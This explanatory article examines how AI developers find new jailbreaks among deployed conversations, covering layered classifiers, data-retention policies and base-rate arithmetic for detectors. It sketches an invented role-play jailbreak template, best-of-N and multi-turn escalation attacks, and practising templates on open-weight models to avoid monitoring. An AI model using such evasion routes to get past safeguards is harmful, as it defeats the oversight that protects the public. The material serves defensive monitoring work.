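# How AI developers find new jailbreaks in the conversations their models are having

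## What a new jailbreak is and where a developer could notice it

A jailbreak, or bypass, is a way of prompting an AI model that gets past its safeguards, so that the model gives help its developer meant to block. The safeguards come in layers. For Claude Fable 5, released in June 2026, Anthropic lists training the model to refuse, automated filters that check the conversation, limits on who gets access to what, and monitoring after the fact. Jailbreaks are possible because developers want a model to follow instructions but also to refuse harmful ones, and these aims sometimes conflict, as Kumari describes in *Explained*.

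Developers learn of some jailbreaks from outside sources. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes paying bounties to people who report jailbreaks and working with firms that monitor public forums and black markets. But if users keep a jailbreak to themselves, the developer can find traces of it only in the conversations where they use it, which are mixed in with millions of ordinary ones.

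### Template, payload and breadth

Take an invented example. A user asks the model to play an innkeeper in a stage play, a man with an answer for every traveller, and then writes the first traveller's line: REQUEST. The capitals stand for whatever the user wants to know. The innkeeper scene is the jailbreak template, the reusable wording meant to defeat the safeguard, and whatever replaces the capitals is the payload. Piet, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, write a malicious prompt $x$ as

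$$x = e \parallel p,$$

an exploit $e$ (their word for the template) joined to a payload $p$. The notation is trivial, but it captures something that several detection methods lean on: $e$ can stay the same while $p$ changes.

A universal jailbreak works for a wide range of harmful requests, while a narrow one works only for a specific request or behaviour. Definitions differ on how wide that range must be. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reserves "universal" for a strategy that reliably draws out detailed, specific answers to the vast majority of questions in one domain, here chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic and OpenAI, has instead drafted a scale for how broadly a jailbreak works. According to Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability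 gains*, a jailbreak that works for one specific action scores zero, and one that carries over to at least two unrelated categories of cyber operation without redesign scores three.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) adds a milder category, the "minor" jailbreak. Anthropic sets its filters to block some requests that are probably harmless, as a safety margin. A minor jailbreak gets only these requests through.

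A broad jailbreak is more dangerous than a narrow one, but it also gives a developer more chances to notice it. Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) assumes that a non-expert trying to build a weapon would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, and so would have to use a template repeatedly. A narrow jailbreak may leave only one odd conversation. Piet and colleagues believe that most jailbreaks seen in the wild so far are universal, because a template made for one payload is useless to anyone else. They may be right, but their main source of jailbreaks was a website where people shared universal templates, so it would have contained few narrow ones even if those were common.

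### One conversation, from prompt to reviewer

Suppose the user sends the innkeeper prompt to a deployed model. An automated filter called an input classifier first checks whether the prompt is harmful. Sharma and colleagues built their classifier by further training a language model on artificial examples. They listed permitted and forbidden kinds of content, had another model generate conversations of each kind, and then made more versions by paraphrasing them, translating them and applying known jailbreak techniques. If the classifier judges the prompt harmful, the system blocks it. On Fable 5, the user gets a notice and the request goes to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8.

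If the input classifier does not flag the innkeeper, the model may still refuse because of its own training. If the model complies, an output classifier checks the answer as it is being written. In the design of Sharma and colleagues, this classifier estimates after every token (a word or piece of a word) how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off once the estimate passes a threshold.

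A flag is the mark a classifier puts on a conversation it classifies as suspicious. Flagging and blocking are separate events, which Sharma and colleagues discovered by accident when they paid outsiders to attack a prototype. One report looked like a universal jailbreak, but the cause was a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the output classifier had flagged the answer.

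Newer systems separate the two on purpose. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) replaced the pair of filters with an "exchange classifier", which judges the answer together with its prompt, because some answers look harmless without the question. To save computing power, they then put a lightweight classifier in front of it, which screens all traffic and passes on about 10%. Only the second, stronger classifier can refuse. In their final version, the first classifier is a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers the model already computes as it writes. Exchanges that the first classifier passes on and the second clears are an obvious place to look for near misses.

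After a conversation ends, the developer may keep a record of the prompt and the answer. How long it keeps the record, and for which customers, depends on contract and policy. In June 2026 Anthropic announced that it would require 30 days' retention for its most capable models. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports that by September the company was offering business customers safeguards that it considers equivalent to keeping nothing while still letting it police misuse.

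If a conversation was recorded, other programs can review it later, which Anthropic calls offline monitoring. These programs may pass a suspicious conversation to a human reviewer, who decides whether the innkeeper scene was a jailbreak or a playwright's work.

A blocking filter has to decide on every conversation while the user waits, and each false positive denies someone a legitimate answer. Offline monitoring, which analyzes conversations afterward, isn't under the same limits on time and computing power, so it can use stronger classifiers, and Anthropic says it performs better for that reason. But it can't intervene right away, so by the time anyone notices a jailbreak, the user already has the answer. The developer can still use the results to estimate how often the live filters fail and to retrain them on the examples found, which protects against the next person who uses the same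 jailbreak.

Four measures describe how well any of this works:

- Recall, also called the true positive rate, is the share of real jailbreaks that a method flags.
- Precision is the share of flagged conversations that really are jailbreaks.
- The false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations that a method wrongly flags.
- The base rate is the share of all conversations that contain a jailbreak.

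Developers most readily publish the share of all traffic that their system flags, rightly or wrongly, which anyone with the logs can compute. When Cunningham and colleagues ran their final system on live traffic, it flagged 0.05%. Recall is much harder to measure because it requires a count of the jailbreaks that nobody caught. Anthropic partly gets around this by running its monitoring classifiers on traffic from its bounty programme, where it knows that people are trying to get past the filters, and checking how many of those people the classifiers detect. It is unclear how well the results apply to users who are hiding what they're doing.

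### Three kinds of novelty

The mildest kind of new jailbreak is a new wording of a known technique. For example, the innkeeper becomes a ship's doctor and the traveller becomes a passenger. Filters work best against this kind. One way Anthropic responds to a new jailbreak is to have a language model write many variants of it and then retrain the classifier on them. Anthropic reports that this substantially reduces the success of attacks like the ones observed, and helps less against attacks that differ from them.

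A new technique gets past the safeguard in a different way, without the innkeeper and perhaps without a story. Cunningham and colleagues developed the exchange classifier in response to a case like this. Testers had found classes of attack that the older pair of filters missed, including some whose answers made sense only when read with their prompts. An output filter that did not receive the prompt would struggle to catch those however many examples it was trained on, so they changed the architecture. Repair times also differ. Anthropic expects to adjust a classifier within one to ten days in many cases, but allows weeks to months for an attack that exposes a fundamental weakness.

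A known technique can also count as a new jailbreak when it starts to work on a new model. Which techniques work depends on the model and its filters as much as on the wording. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines*, a vendor's own count, gives 130 working jailbreaks on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5, the last after a test that ended early. These falling totals don't by themselves show an old technique starting to work again, but measurements by Cunningham and colleagues suggest one way it could happen. Disguising a request tends to make the model worse at answering it. Claude Opus 4 got 74.2% of a set of hard science questions right when asked plainly, and 32.3% and 49% under two jailbreaks. A stronger model might lose as much ability and still have enough left to be worth misusing.

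This last kind is easy to overlook because the developer may already have the template on file, marked as a failure. The prompt matches an old record, and the only new thing in the conversation is that the model answered.

### Why an input filter can miss a new technique

An input classifier learns from examples where to draw the line between harmless and harmful prompts. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, notes that such a model only approximates the boundary from its training data, and that better data improves the approximation but no model generalises perfectly. A prompt built on an unfamiliar technique may share few features with the harmful examples and many with the harmless ones. Piet and colleagues stress that unseen jailbreaks often differ substantially from earlier ones, and they also found that a fixed detector got worse over the months after its training.

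Filters can catch some jailbreaks that are new to them. In automated tests that included novel attempts, the classifiers of Sharma and colleagues raised the share of jailbreak attempts refused from 14% to over 95%. But a determined person, unlike a fixed test set, responds to being blocked. Cunningham and colleagues report that no single jailbreak from the bounty programme got full answers to all their test questions from the two-stage system they built before adding probes. Experts outside the programme did find universal jailbreaks for that system, using automated tools and a great deal of effort.

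When an input classifier misses a new jailbreak, the conversation goes unflagged, just as a harmless one would. A developer who reviews only flagged conversations will find plenty of variations on old jailbreaks but may never find the new one.

Anthropic says it monitors conversations because its filters have limits. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, dated June 12, 2026, the company writes that "perfect jailbreak resistance does not appear to be possible today". It says its strategy is therefore to make jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to monitor closely enough to detect and shut down the ones that succeed. It gives the same reason for the 30-day retention rule. Anthropic had an interest in saying this, since the government had acted over a reported bypass that same day. Still, CNAS takes much the same view of what is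 possible in principle, but adds that in practice developers can harden their defences enough to keep attacks to a minimum.

So developers have to search for new techniques using evidence other than the input filter's result. The most direct evidence is the model's answer. If the model explained something it should have refused to explain, something went wrong, whatever the prompt looked like. Piet and colleagues use one detector that sees only the prompt and stops known threats before the model answers, and another that can also use the answer and looks for new threats. However, a harmful answer doesn't prove that someone used a jailbreak, because models sometimes give harmful answers when nobody has tried to trick them.

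A prompt's resemblance to other prompts is a weaker clue in any single case, but a developer can notice it even when the model gives no harmful answer. If forty users send the innkeeper scene, each with a different question at the end, they probably got it from the same place. But the developer can't notice the resemblance until the template has spread or one person has used it many times.

Some misuse is visible only across requests. Kumari describes a technique in which a user starts with ordinary questions and moves step by step towards restricted material, so that no single message need look alarming. An attacker can also split the work across separate conversations. Anthropic defended its retention rule in an August 2026 risk report by saying that keeping the data was essential to detect sophisticated attacks "that span multiple requests" (quoted in Axios, *OpenAI previews zero-retention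 safety system as Anthropic requires data logs*, 2026).

That leaves the judgement of a reviewer, who can ask what the user gained. Anthropic considered this question when it rated the bypass that led to the June suspension of Fable 5. Amazon researchers had got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to produce code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic gave the same tasks to weaker models, found that they could do them too, and classed the bypass as minor. Anthropic was judging its own product during a dispute with the government, so its rating may be biased.

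## Which conversations a developer is able to examine

Every method for finding jailbreaks in live use needs the text of the conversation or something computed from it. A program can read the text while the model is answering or read a stored copy later. If the innkeeper prompt gets past the live filters and nobody stores it, the developer can't compare it with other prompts, re-test it or show it to a reviewer. A developer's ability to find jailbreaks therefore depends first on how the user reached the model and on what the contract for that route lets the developer keep.

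### What each route leaves behind

Consumer chat is the easiest to examine. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* states that the company already stores what people type into its Free, Pro and Max plans, along with Claude's answers, under a separate consumer policy. OpenAI has never exempted ChatGPT's consumer plans from storage, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*. Workplace chat is similar. Anthropic stores conversations in its chat product for organisations for as long as each organisation's settings specify, according to its *API and data retention*.

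Programmers and businesses mostly use an API, an interface through which their own software sends prompts to the model. By default, OpenAI records API traffic in abuse monitoring logs, which may contain prompts, answers and classifier results. It keeps these logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or to protect its services or other people from harm. Anthropic says that by default it stores no conversation content from its API, unless the model is one of its most capable or a feature needs the content to be stored. For example, it keeps batch jobs for 29 days and transcripts of its hosted agents until the customer deletes them.

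Some customers have a stricter agreement, called zero data retention, under which the developer doesn't store prompts or answers after returning the answer. Even then, Anthropic keeps the results of its safety classifiers and may keep a flagged chat or session for up to two years. OpenAI keeps images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material, which US law requires it to report.

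The exception for flagged chats is of limited help in finding new jailbreaks, because it covers only what the classifier catches. A chat that rewords an old template may be flagged and kept for two years, while one that uses a new technique the classifier misses is deleted as soon as the model has answered.

Many companies buy a model through a cloud provider, and who holds their data depends on the product. When Amazon sells Claude through Claude Platform on AWS, Anthropic is the data processor (the firm that handles the data on the customer's behalf) and follows the same rules as on its own API. When Amazon sells it through Amazon Bedrock, Amazon is the processor, and any stored conversations stay in Amazon's environment. A later edition of Anthropic's *API and data retention* makes the same distinction for Google Cloud, between a version of the service that Anthropic manages and one that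 Google manages. So if a jailbreak circulates only among Bedrock customers, Amazon holds any stored conversations that contain it, and Anthropic's staff would need Amazon's cooperation to study them.

### The 30-day rule and its partial reversal

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic began to require that all prompts and answers be stored for 30 days for a group of models it calls Covered Models. The group at first consisted of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and now also includes version 5.1 of each. The rule overrode zero-retention agreements wherever Anthropic's models were sold, including the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. On Anthropic's own platform, a customer could switch storage on for one workspace and leave its others exempt. If a customer had not switched storage on for any workspace, the API returned an error when it tried to use Fable 5.

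Anthropic also restricted access to the stored text, which none of its staff can read by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open a conversation through a controlled path, for instance after an automated flag, and a log they can't alter or suppress records each time they do. Anthropic automatically deletes the text after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires keeping it. These controls are sensible, but they seem to leave little room for a person to browse unflagged conversations for anything odd, so software has to do that work.

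Anthropic argued that some attacks are visible only across many requests. One example it gave was best-of-N jailbreaking, in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a prompt, hoping that one will work. It also named state-sponsored espionage and data extortion.

Business customers objected, especially in regulated industries. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* summarises feedback from more than 100 of them. A firm that lets another vendor store its data has to notify its own customers and update its contracts. Many firms also work under rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public information or drug-safety reports, so Anthropic's reviewers should not read such material, however careful they are.

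An Anthropic report had predicted that customers used to zero retention would dislike the policy, and that it could hurt the business if competitors didn't follow, according to Metz's *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*. Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* reports that Anthropic chose not to impose the policy on the latest version of Opus, another of its model lines.

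OpenAI did not follow, and on August 19 it previewed Private Safety Processing, a system for spotting misuse across requests while keeping its zero-retention promise. A day later, according to The Stack, Sholto Douglas of Anthropic's technical staff wrote that his company was building something similar. Anthropic announced the system on September 1 as Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and gave eligible customers zero retention on Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 until it was ready.

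This concession was awkward because Anthropic argued in the same announcement that it isn't enough to analyse each interaction separately and then discard it at once. For customers who accepted the offer, it went back to doing roughly that until at least late November, when it opened the new system as a public beta.

Business customers on the new system must still keep prompts and answers for 30 days, but they can keep them in their own cloud accounts. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback*, the June policy still applies to everyone else who uses the Mythos-class models.

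### Monitoring records that the developer does not hold

Both new systems depend on somebody storing the conversations. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, explains in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information over time. The two companies changed who holds the record and who can read it.

In Anthropic's system, the live filters still check each request. The prompt and answer then go into a storage account that the customer rents from its cloud provider, encrypted with the customer's own keys. Anthropic says that neither it nor the cloud provider keeps a copy after the transfer, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026). Monitoring software periodically scans a rolling window of the stored traffic for signs of serious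 misuse, such as attempts to develop offensive cyber or biological capabilities, or a stranger using stolen login details. The customer's keys keep people from reading the text, but presumably not the software, which has to read it to detect misuse.

When the scanner finds a suspicious pattern, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case. The customer's security team can fetch the case from storage or load it into the system it already uses for security alerts. The case contains no prompts or answers, so the team looks those up in its own records.

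In September, Anthropic said these flags would go directly to the customer. By November, it said it would also receive an alert. Jon Turow, the company's head of safeguards for its most advanced models, told Metz that Anthropic could not open the data behind that alert. On Bedrock and the Google-managed service, the cloud provider runs the safeguards and the data stays in the provider's environment. Support for Microsoft Foundry is planned but not yet available.

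OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes a similar design, except that the text can either stay on the customer's infrastructure or go onto OpenAI's, encrypted with keys that OpenAI's staff don't have. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. When they find one, the customer receives the full alert, while OpenAI's staff receive only its category and severity, which OpenAI uses to decide whether to act against the account. To appeal, a customer can investigate in its own records and choose to share the relevant text. By late November, OpenAI listed the system among its API options and required customers who combine it with zero retention to set up their own storage.

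Suppose someone at a bank uses the innkeeper template forty times in a week, each time with a different question about breaking into computers. Under Anthropic's June rule, an approved reviewer could open the flagged conversations and read the template. The company could then try it on its models, generate variants and retrain its filters. Under either of the newer systems, the developer learns that an account shows signs of serious cyber misuse, but not what the user wrote. It may suspend the account, but it can't re-test the prompt or look for the same wording in other customers' traffic unless the bank shares the prompt.

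The bank may not think of doing so. Its security team wants to know whether an employee or an intruder broke the rules, and has little reason to ask whether the template is new. The team also has to find the time. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* points out that customers must now staff the alert queue themselves. Anthropic has also ruled out using the stored text to train either classifiers or models. In June, it had defended retention partly because it let the company research and mitigate jailbreaks. The new system may catch misusers about as well as the old one did, but it gives Anthropic much less to learn from.

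Software could recover some of this by computing a fingerprint of a template inside each customer's account and comparing the fingerprints across customers, without anyone reading a conversation. A category and a severity rating are too coarse to show that two customers' conversations share a template.

OpenAI can notify a customer in writing that a particular model is no longer eligible for zero retention. It can then store the customer's conversations with that model under two arrangements. Under Private Retention, OpenAI keeps the text in its own encrypted logs, which people may review only if the law requires it. Under Safety Retention, which is reserved for investigating or preventing severe risks, its staff may read conversations that classifiers have flagged. OpenAI's rules for one API service add that Private Retention may cover "a sample of requests" as well as flagged content. That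 sample could be valuable because it might include jailbreaks that no classifier flagged, though normally only automated reviewers would examine them.

OpenAI is also testing a way to limit its own access to conversations. On November 25, its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced a pilot of Private Inference with a small group of customers. According to *OpenAI Starts Testing Private Inference* (Faisal, 2026), prompts and answers stay encrypted while isolated hardware processes them, so OpenAI can't read them. Any safety check that needs the text would presumably have to run inside the same hardware.

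### What privacy protects and what storage buys

Storing conversations puts users' privacy at risk even if everyone at the AI company means well, because a conversation can leak, a court can demand it, and the company can find new uses for it. IBTimes Australia's *Inside Project Lily* recounts an investigation by the news site 404 Media, which found that OpenAI had hired hundreds of contractors to read excerpts of real ChatGPT conversations and rate possible answers. OpenAI first runs the text through a filter that removes names, addresses and similar details, but it acknowledged that the filter can miss some. In some of the conversations, users had asked ChatGPT to keep what they wrote confidential.

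The contractors were working to improve the chatbot, so the case is little evidence of how OpenAI treats its abuse logs. But people did read stored chats for a purpose that many users wouldn't expect. Business customers had the bargaining power to get records moved out of the developer's reach, while consumers don't have the same terms, so the new jailbreaks a developer finds will probably lean towards the ones that consumers use.

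Exempt customers such as banks and law firms are mostly trustworthy, but the safety case is stronger because their accounts can be stolen. Anthropic reports that some of the misuse it has found involved stolen business credentials, and anyone who steals a bank's login also gets the bank's privacy protections. Help Net Security cites an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted roughly 50 organisations, in which one AI agent assigned attack tasks to others and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Those sessions would be hard to connect using a filter that discards each request after checking it.

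Storage also lets a developer search old conversations when it learns of a new jailbreak template, for instance from a bounty report, and find out who has already used it and what they obtained.

Outsiders will find it hard to judge how much the 30 days add. Anthropic doesn't say in its retention policy or its September announcement how many attacks it would have missed without stored records, or why it chose 30 days. In its own scenario for weapons development, a non-expert asks questions over weeks or months, so a 30-day window might never contain the whole series. A longer window would be better for finding such attacks but worse for privacy, and without published results there is no good way to decide how long it should be.

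### Traffic that stays out of sight

A developer can't examine every conversation, whichever system it adopts. Anthropic's 30-day rule covers only its most capable models, so customers can still have plain zero retention on the others. OpenAI writes in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it monitors its frontier models across "most" internal and external deployment settings, which implies that it doesn't monitor them in some. In an exempt conversation, the developer can notice a jailbreak only through its live filters.

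Deleting old logs also limits what a developer can examine. If a researcher reports the innkeeper template on August 1, a developer that keeps logs for 30 days can look for anyone who used it in July. But if somebody used it in May and no classifier flagged it, the record is gone, and the developer can't tell whether the template has been circulating for a month or for a year.

Conversations with open-weight models are even harder for a developer to examine. Anyone can download the trained parameters and run the model on their own machine, where prompts don't pass through the developer's filters or enter its logs. Attackers can also practise jailbreak templates on a downloaded copy. If a template that works there also works on a hosted model, the hosted model's developer receives only the finished version, without the failed attempts that might have drawn attention to it.

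## Why rare jailbreaks are hard to find among millions of conversations

A developer that can read its users' conversations still has to choose which ones to read. Nearly all conversations are harmless, so even a filter that is rarely wrong can flag more harmless conversations than jailbreaks.

Suppose a developer handles 10 million conversations a day and 1,000 of them contain a jailbreak, numbers chosen for easy arithmetic. Suppose also that its filter has a recall of 99.7% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, the figures that Piet and colleagues report for a detector they retrained every week. The filter flags 997 of the 1,000 jailbreaks and misses three. It also flags 0.1% of the 9,999,000 harmless conversations, or 9,999. About 9% of the day's 10,996 flagged conversations therefore contain a jailbreak.

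### Precision depends on the base rate

Bayes' rule gives the general formula. Write $b$ for the base rate, $R$ for recall and $F$ for the false positive rate. The chance that a randomly chosen conversation contains a jailbreak and gets a flag is $Rb$. The chance that it is harmless and gets a flag anyway is $F(1-b)$. Precision is the first of these divided by their sum:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{Rb}{Rb + F(1-b)}$$

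It can be easier to think in odds:

$$\frac{\text{true flags}}{\text{false flags}} = \frac{R}{F} \times \frac{b}{1-b}$$

In the example, $R/F$ is 997, so a flag multiplies the odds of a jailbreak by 997. But the odds started at 1 to 9,999, so even after the flag they are only about 1 to 10.

The same detector would have much higher precision on the benchmark that Piet and colleagues built, which has 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts. With the same recall and false positive rate, it would flag about 3,888 jailbreaks and 20 harmless prompts, for a precision of about 99.5%. The precision is higher only because one in six prompts in the benchmark is a jailbreak. A benchmark needs plenty of jailbreaks to measure recall, but developers can learn almost nothing about a detector's precision on live traffic from its precision on the benchmark.

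While cleaning their data, Piet and colleagues counted the jailbreaks in about 19,700 prompts from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations. They had an open model called Mistral answer each prompt, used an automated tool to pick out the toxic answers, and read the 1,200 prompts behind them. They found 54 jailbreaks, or 0.27% of the 19,700 prompts. The true number is probably higher, because they did not read the prompts that failed to get a toxic answer from Mistral.

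That is 27 times the rate assumed above and would raise the detector's precision to about 73%. But the prompts date from 2023 and came from a service open to the public, so the rate may not hold for a commercial model today. The count also covers jailbreaks for any kind of toxic content. A developer that cares mostly about biological weapons is looking for a small fraction of those jailbreaks, and its base rate could easily be below 1 in 10,000.

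| Setting | Base rate | Precision of the same detector |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 1 in 6 | 99.5% |
| WildChat count | 1 in 365 | 73% |
| Running example | 1 in 10,000 | 9% |
| One jailbreak per million conversations | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.1% |

In the example, improving recall would barely raise precision. A filter that caught all 1,000 jailbreaks would still have a precision of about 9%. Cutting the false positive rate to 0.01% would raise precision to about 50%.

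Finding new jailbreaks is harder still, because most of the 997 true flags will be for techniques the developer already knows. If five of them use a new technique, only about one in 2,200 flags, including the false ones, will show the developer something new.

### The same problem in intrusion detection

Computer security researchers faced this problem long before chatbots. In *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), Axelsson considered programs that search activity logs for break-ins. He imagined a small site with a couple of dozen users, whose machines write a million log records a day. He assumed two attempted intrusions a day, each affecting ten records, so 1 record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion.

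Axelsson calculated that if the detector caught every intrusion and had a false alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, about 66% of its alarms would be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, 58% would still be real. But with a false alarm rate of 1 in 1,000, only about 2% would be real, even if the detector never missed an intrusion. He concluded that false alarms limit a detector's usefulness more than missed intrusions do.

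At the lowest of these false alarm rates, the site would have about one false alarm a day, which a security officer could easily investigate. Axelsson still worried that the officer would learn to ignore the alarms. He found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of operators in settings such as power stations and paper mills suggested that most people stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. People who review AI conversations may not react the same way, since reading flags is their main job.

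Axelsson also compared signature detection, which looks for patterns known from earlier attacks, with anomaly detection, which looks for anything unusual. In the tests he reviewed, some signature detectors came close to the false alarm rate he thought necessary, but their detection rates fell sharply on attacks the designers hadn't seen. Anomaly detectors could potentially catch new attacks, but they produced at least ten times too many false alarms. A developer looking for new jailbreaks has the same problem. A filter trained on old templates may miss the innkeeper scene, while a filter that flags every odd prompt will catch it but also flag many harmless prompts from playwrights.

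His numbers are illustrative, and he says the probabilities behind them are subjective. The test results are also more than 25 years old. But the arithmetic holds for any detector, and later work has mostly focused on what to do about it. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, for instance, notes that acting on every signal is too costly and ignoring them all makes the detector useless. It analyses "waiting-time policies" for deciding how to respond.

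A developer has one advantage over Axelsson's security officer because people reuse jailbreak templates. The developer needs to notice only one use to discover a template, so it can set a stricter threshold and miss many of the others. If the stricter threshold lowered recall to 50% and the false positive rate to 0.001%, the filter would flag 500 jailbreaks and about 100 harmless conversations, for a precision of 83%. If each use independently had a 50% chance of being flagged, a template used ten times would go unflagged only about once in a thousand cases.

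The filter's chances of catching each copy aren't independent. Forty copies of the innkeeper scene share nearly all their wording, so a filter that misses one will probably miss most of the others. A stricter threshold gives the developer fewer false alarms, but it tends to lose unfamiliar jailbreaks first because they look least like the examples the filter was trained on. The jailbreaks still flagged are mostly kinds the filter could already recognise.

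### How much Anthropic's classifiers flag

Anthropic's researchers have published the share of live traffic that several versions of their classifiers flag or refuse. The last column applies each rate to the running example.

| System | Source | Flagged or refused | Per 10 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early prototype | Sharma and colleagues | 44% | 4,400,000 |
| Improved version | Sharma and colleagues | 1.74% | 174,000 |
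| Version for chemical weapons only | Sharma and colleagues | 0.38 points above the unguarded model | 38,000 |
| Rebuilt pair of input and output classifiers | Cunningham and colleagues | 0.073% | 7,300 |
| Exchange classifier | Cunningham and colleagues | 0.038% | 3,800 |
| Two-stage system | Cunningham and colleagues | 0.036% | 3,600 |
| Two-stage system with a probe | Cunningham and colleagues | 0.050% | 5,000 |

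The prototype was unusable as a product, and Sharma and colleagues say they built it to prioritize robustness over harmless users' experience. The later improvement is large, but the rows aren't strictly comparable. The 0.38-point figure is the increase in refusals over a model without classifiers, or about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 random conversations. Cunningham and colleagues instead measured the share of queries refused, and their classifiers covered biological, radiological and nuclear weapons as well as chemical ones.

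Cunningham and colleagues compare their final system's refusal rate of 0.050% with the earlier system's 0.38%. This overstates the new design's benefit, because their rebuilt version of the old design refused only 0.073%. Most of the drop therefore seems to have come from something else, perhaps better training or different thresholds. The final system also refuses slightly more than the two before it, but it needs far less compute, and attackers found fewer serious vulnerabilities in it per attempt.

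These rates don't show how many flags were correct, but they limit how high the false positive rate can be. If a system flags 0.050% of all queries, it can't wrongly flag much more than 0.050% of the harmless ones, which is about half the rate in the running example. On 10 million queries it would produce 5,000 flags, and if 997 were jailbreaks, precision would be about 20%. In reality, fewer than 997 of the assumed 1,000 jailbreaks would concern these weapons. A developer that also wanted to catch cyberattacks or fraud would need more filters, each with its own false positives.

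The false positive rate also changes with the traffic. Cunningham and colleagues set their rebuilt pair and their exchange classifier to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, but on production traffic the two refused 0.073% and 0.038%. The 0.1% in the running example comes from a benchmark that takes its harmless prompts from WildChat, so it could be too high or too low for a particular product.

Mistakes can also be concentrated in certain topics, which an average doesn't show. Sharma and colleagues found that their chemical-weapons classifiers increased refusals more noticeably on harmless chemistry questions than on ordinary traffic. Someone searching flagged conversations for new jailbreaks will keep finding the same kinds of harmless users, such as chemistry students.

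### What a second check can do

One remedy is to run a second check on everything the filter flags. Suppose the filter reads only the prompts, and a separate program reads the model's answers. This program recognises 90% of jailbreaks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless conversations. If its mistakes are independent of the filter's, it will keep about 897 of the 997 real jailbreaks and only about 100 of the 9,999 false flags. Precision rises from 9% to 90%, even though the second program is much less accurate than the filter.

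The calculation depends on that independence. The answer check examines only conversations that the prompt filter has already flagged, so the relevant error rate is how often it wrongly flags those. Suppose the filter flags a crime writer's prompt because it mentions poison. The model's answer will probably mention poison too, and the answer check may wrongly flag it for the same reason. If the answer check wrongly flags half of the harmless conversations it examines, about 5,000 false flags remain, and precision is only 15%.

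A check that reads only flagged conversations cannot find the three jailbreaks that the filter missed. The developer could run the answer check on all traffic instead, but its 1% false positive rate would then produce about 100,000 false flags a day. Even then, the check would find few of the missed jailbreaks if a new technique fooled both programs in the same way.

Some evidence suggests that checks are less likely to make the same mistakes when they work from different information. Sharma and colleagues tested their defences on a sample of prompts from people paid to attack them. Attacks succeeded about 14% of the time against a model that relied on its own safety training, and 2% once an input classifier was added. Adding an output classifier as well lowered the rate to 0.5%, so it stopped about three-quarters of the attacks that the input classifier had missed.

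Cunningham and colleagues compared errors more directly by measuring how similarly each pair of three detectors ranked about 7,000 exchanges from attack testing, from least to most suspicious. One detector was their probe, which uses the model's internal numbers, and the other two were external classifiers, separate language models that read the text. The probe agreed less with the larger classifier than the two classifiers agreed with each other, although all three detectors had learned from the same kind of data. Averaging the scores of the probe and the larger classifier also stopped more attacks than averaging the scores of the two classifiers.

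This is a good reason to combine different kinds of check, but it concerns only jailbreak attempts. How much a second check improves precision depends on whether the probe and the classifier wrongly flag the same harmless conversations, and this doesn't show whether they do. The probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, so many false flags may still come from scientists.

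### What a random sample can and cannot find

Every method so far starts from a flag. A developer can also draw conversations at random and have people or programs read them. If the sample holds a share $s$ of all traffic and a jailbreak template appears in $k$ conversations, the chance that the sample contains at least one of them is

$$1 - (1-s)^k.$$

Each use has a chance $1-s$ of staying out of the sample, and the formula multiplies these chances to get the probability that all $k$ stay out.

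Suppose forty of the day's 10 million conversations use the innkeeper scene, and no filter flags any of them. A random sample of 10,000 conversations has a 3.9% chance of containing one, and a sample of 100,000 has a 33% chance. To reach 95%, the developer would have to read about 720,000 conversations every day. Whoever reads them must also recognise the scene as a jailbreak, so the real chances of finding it are lower.

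The formula assumes that each use enters the sample independently. If the developer samples whole accounts instead, and one person is responsible for all forty uses, the sample contains all of them or none. The chance of finding any falls to $s$, or 0.1% for the smaller sample. But a reviewer who draws that account will see all forty conversations together, which makes the template much easier to recognise.

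Random sampling is a poor way to discover a rare jailbreak template. Developers still need it to estimate recall (the share of jailbreaks their detector flags) on live traffic, because reading flagged conversations only lets them estimate precision (the share of flagged conversations that are jailbreaks).

A low rate of jailbreaks among unflagged conversations doesn't show that a filter works well. Axelsson pointed out that when intrusions are very rare, the absence of an alarm almost always means that nothing is wrong, however bad the detector is. In the running example, a filter that never flagged anything would be correct for 99.99% of conversations.

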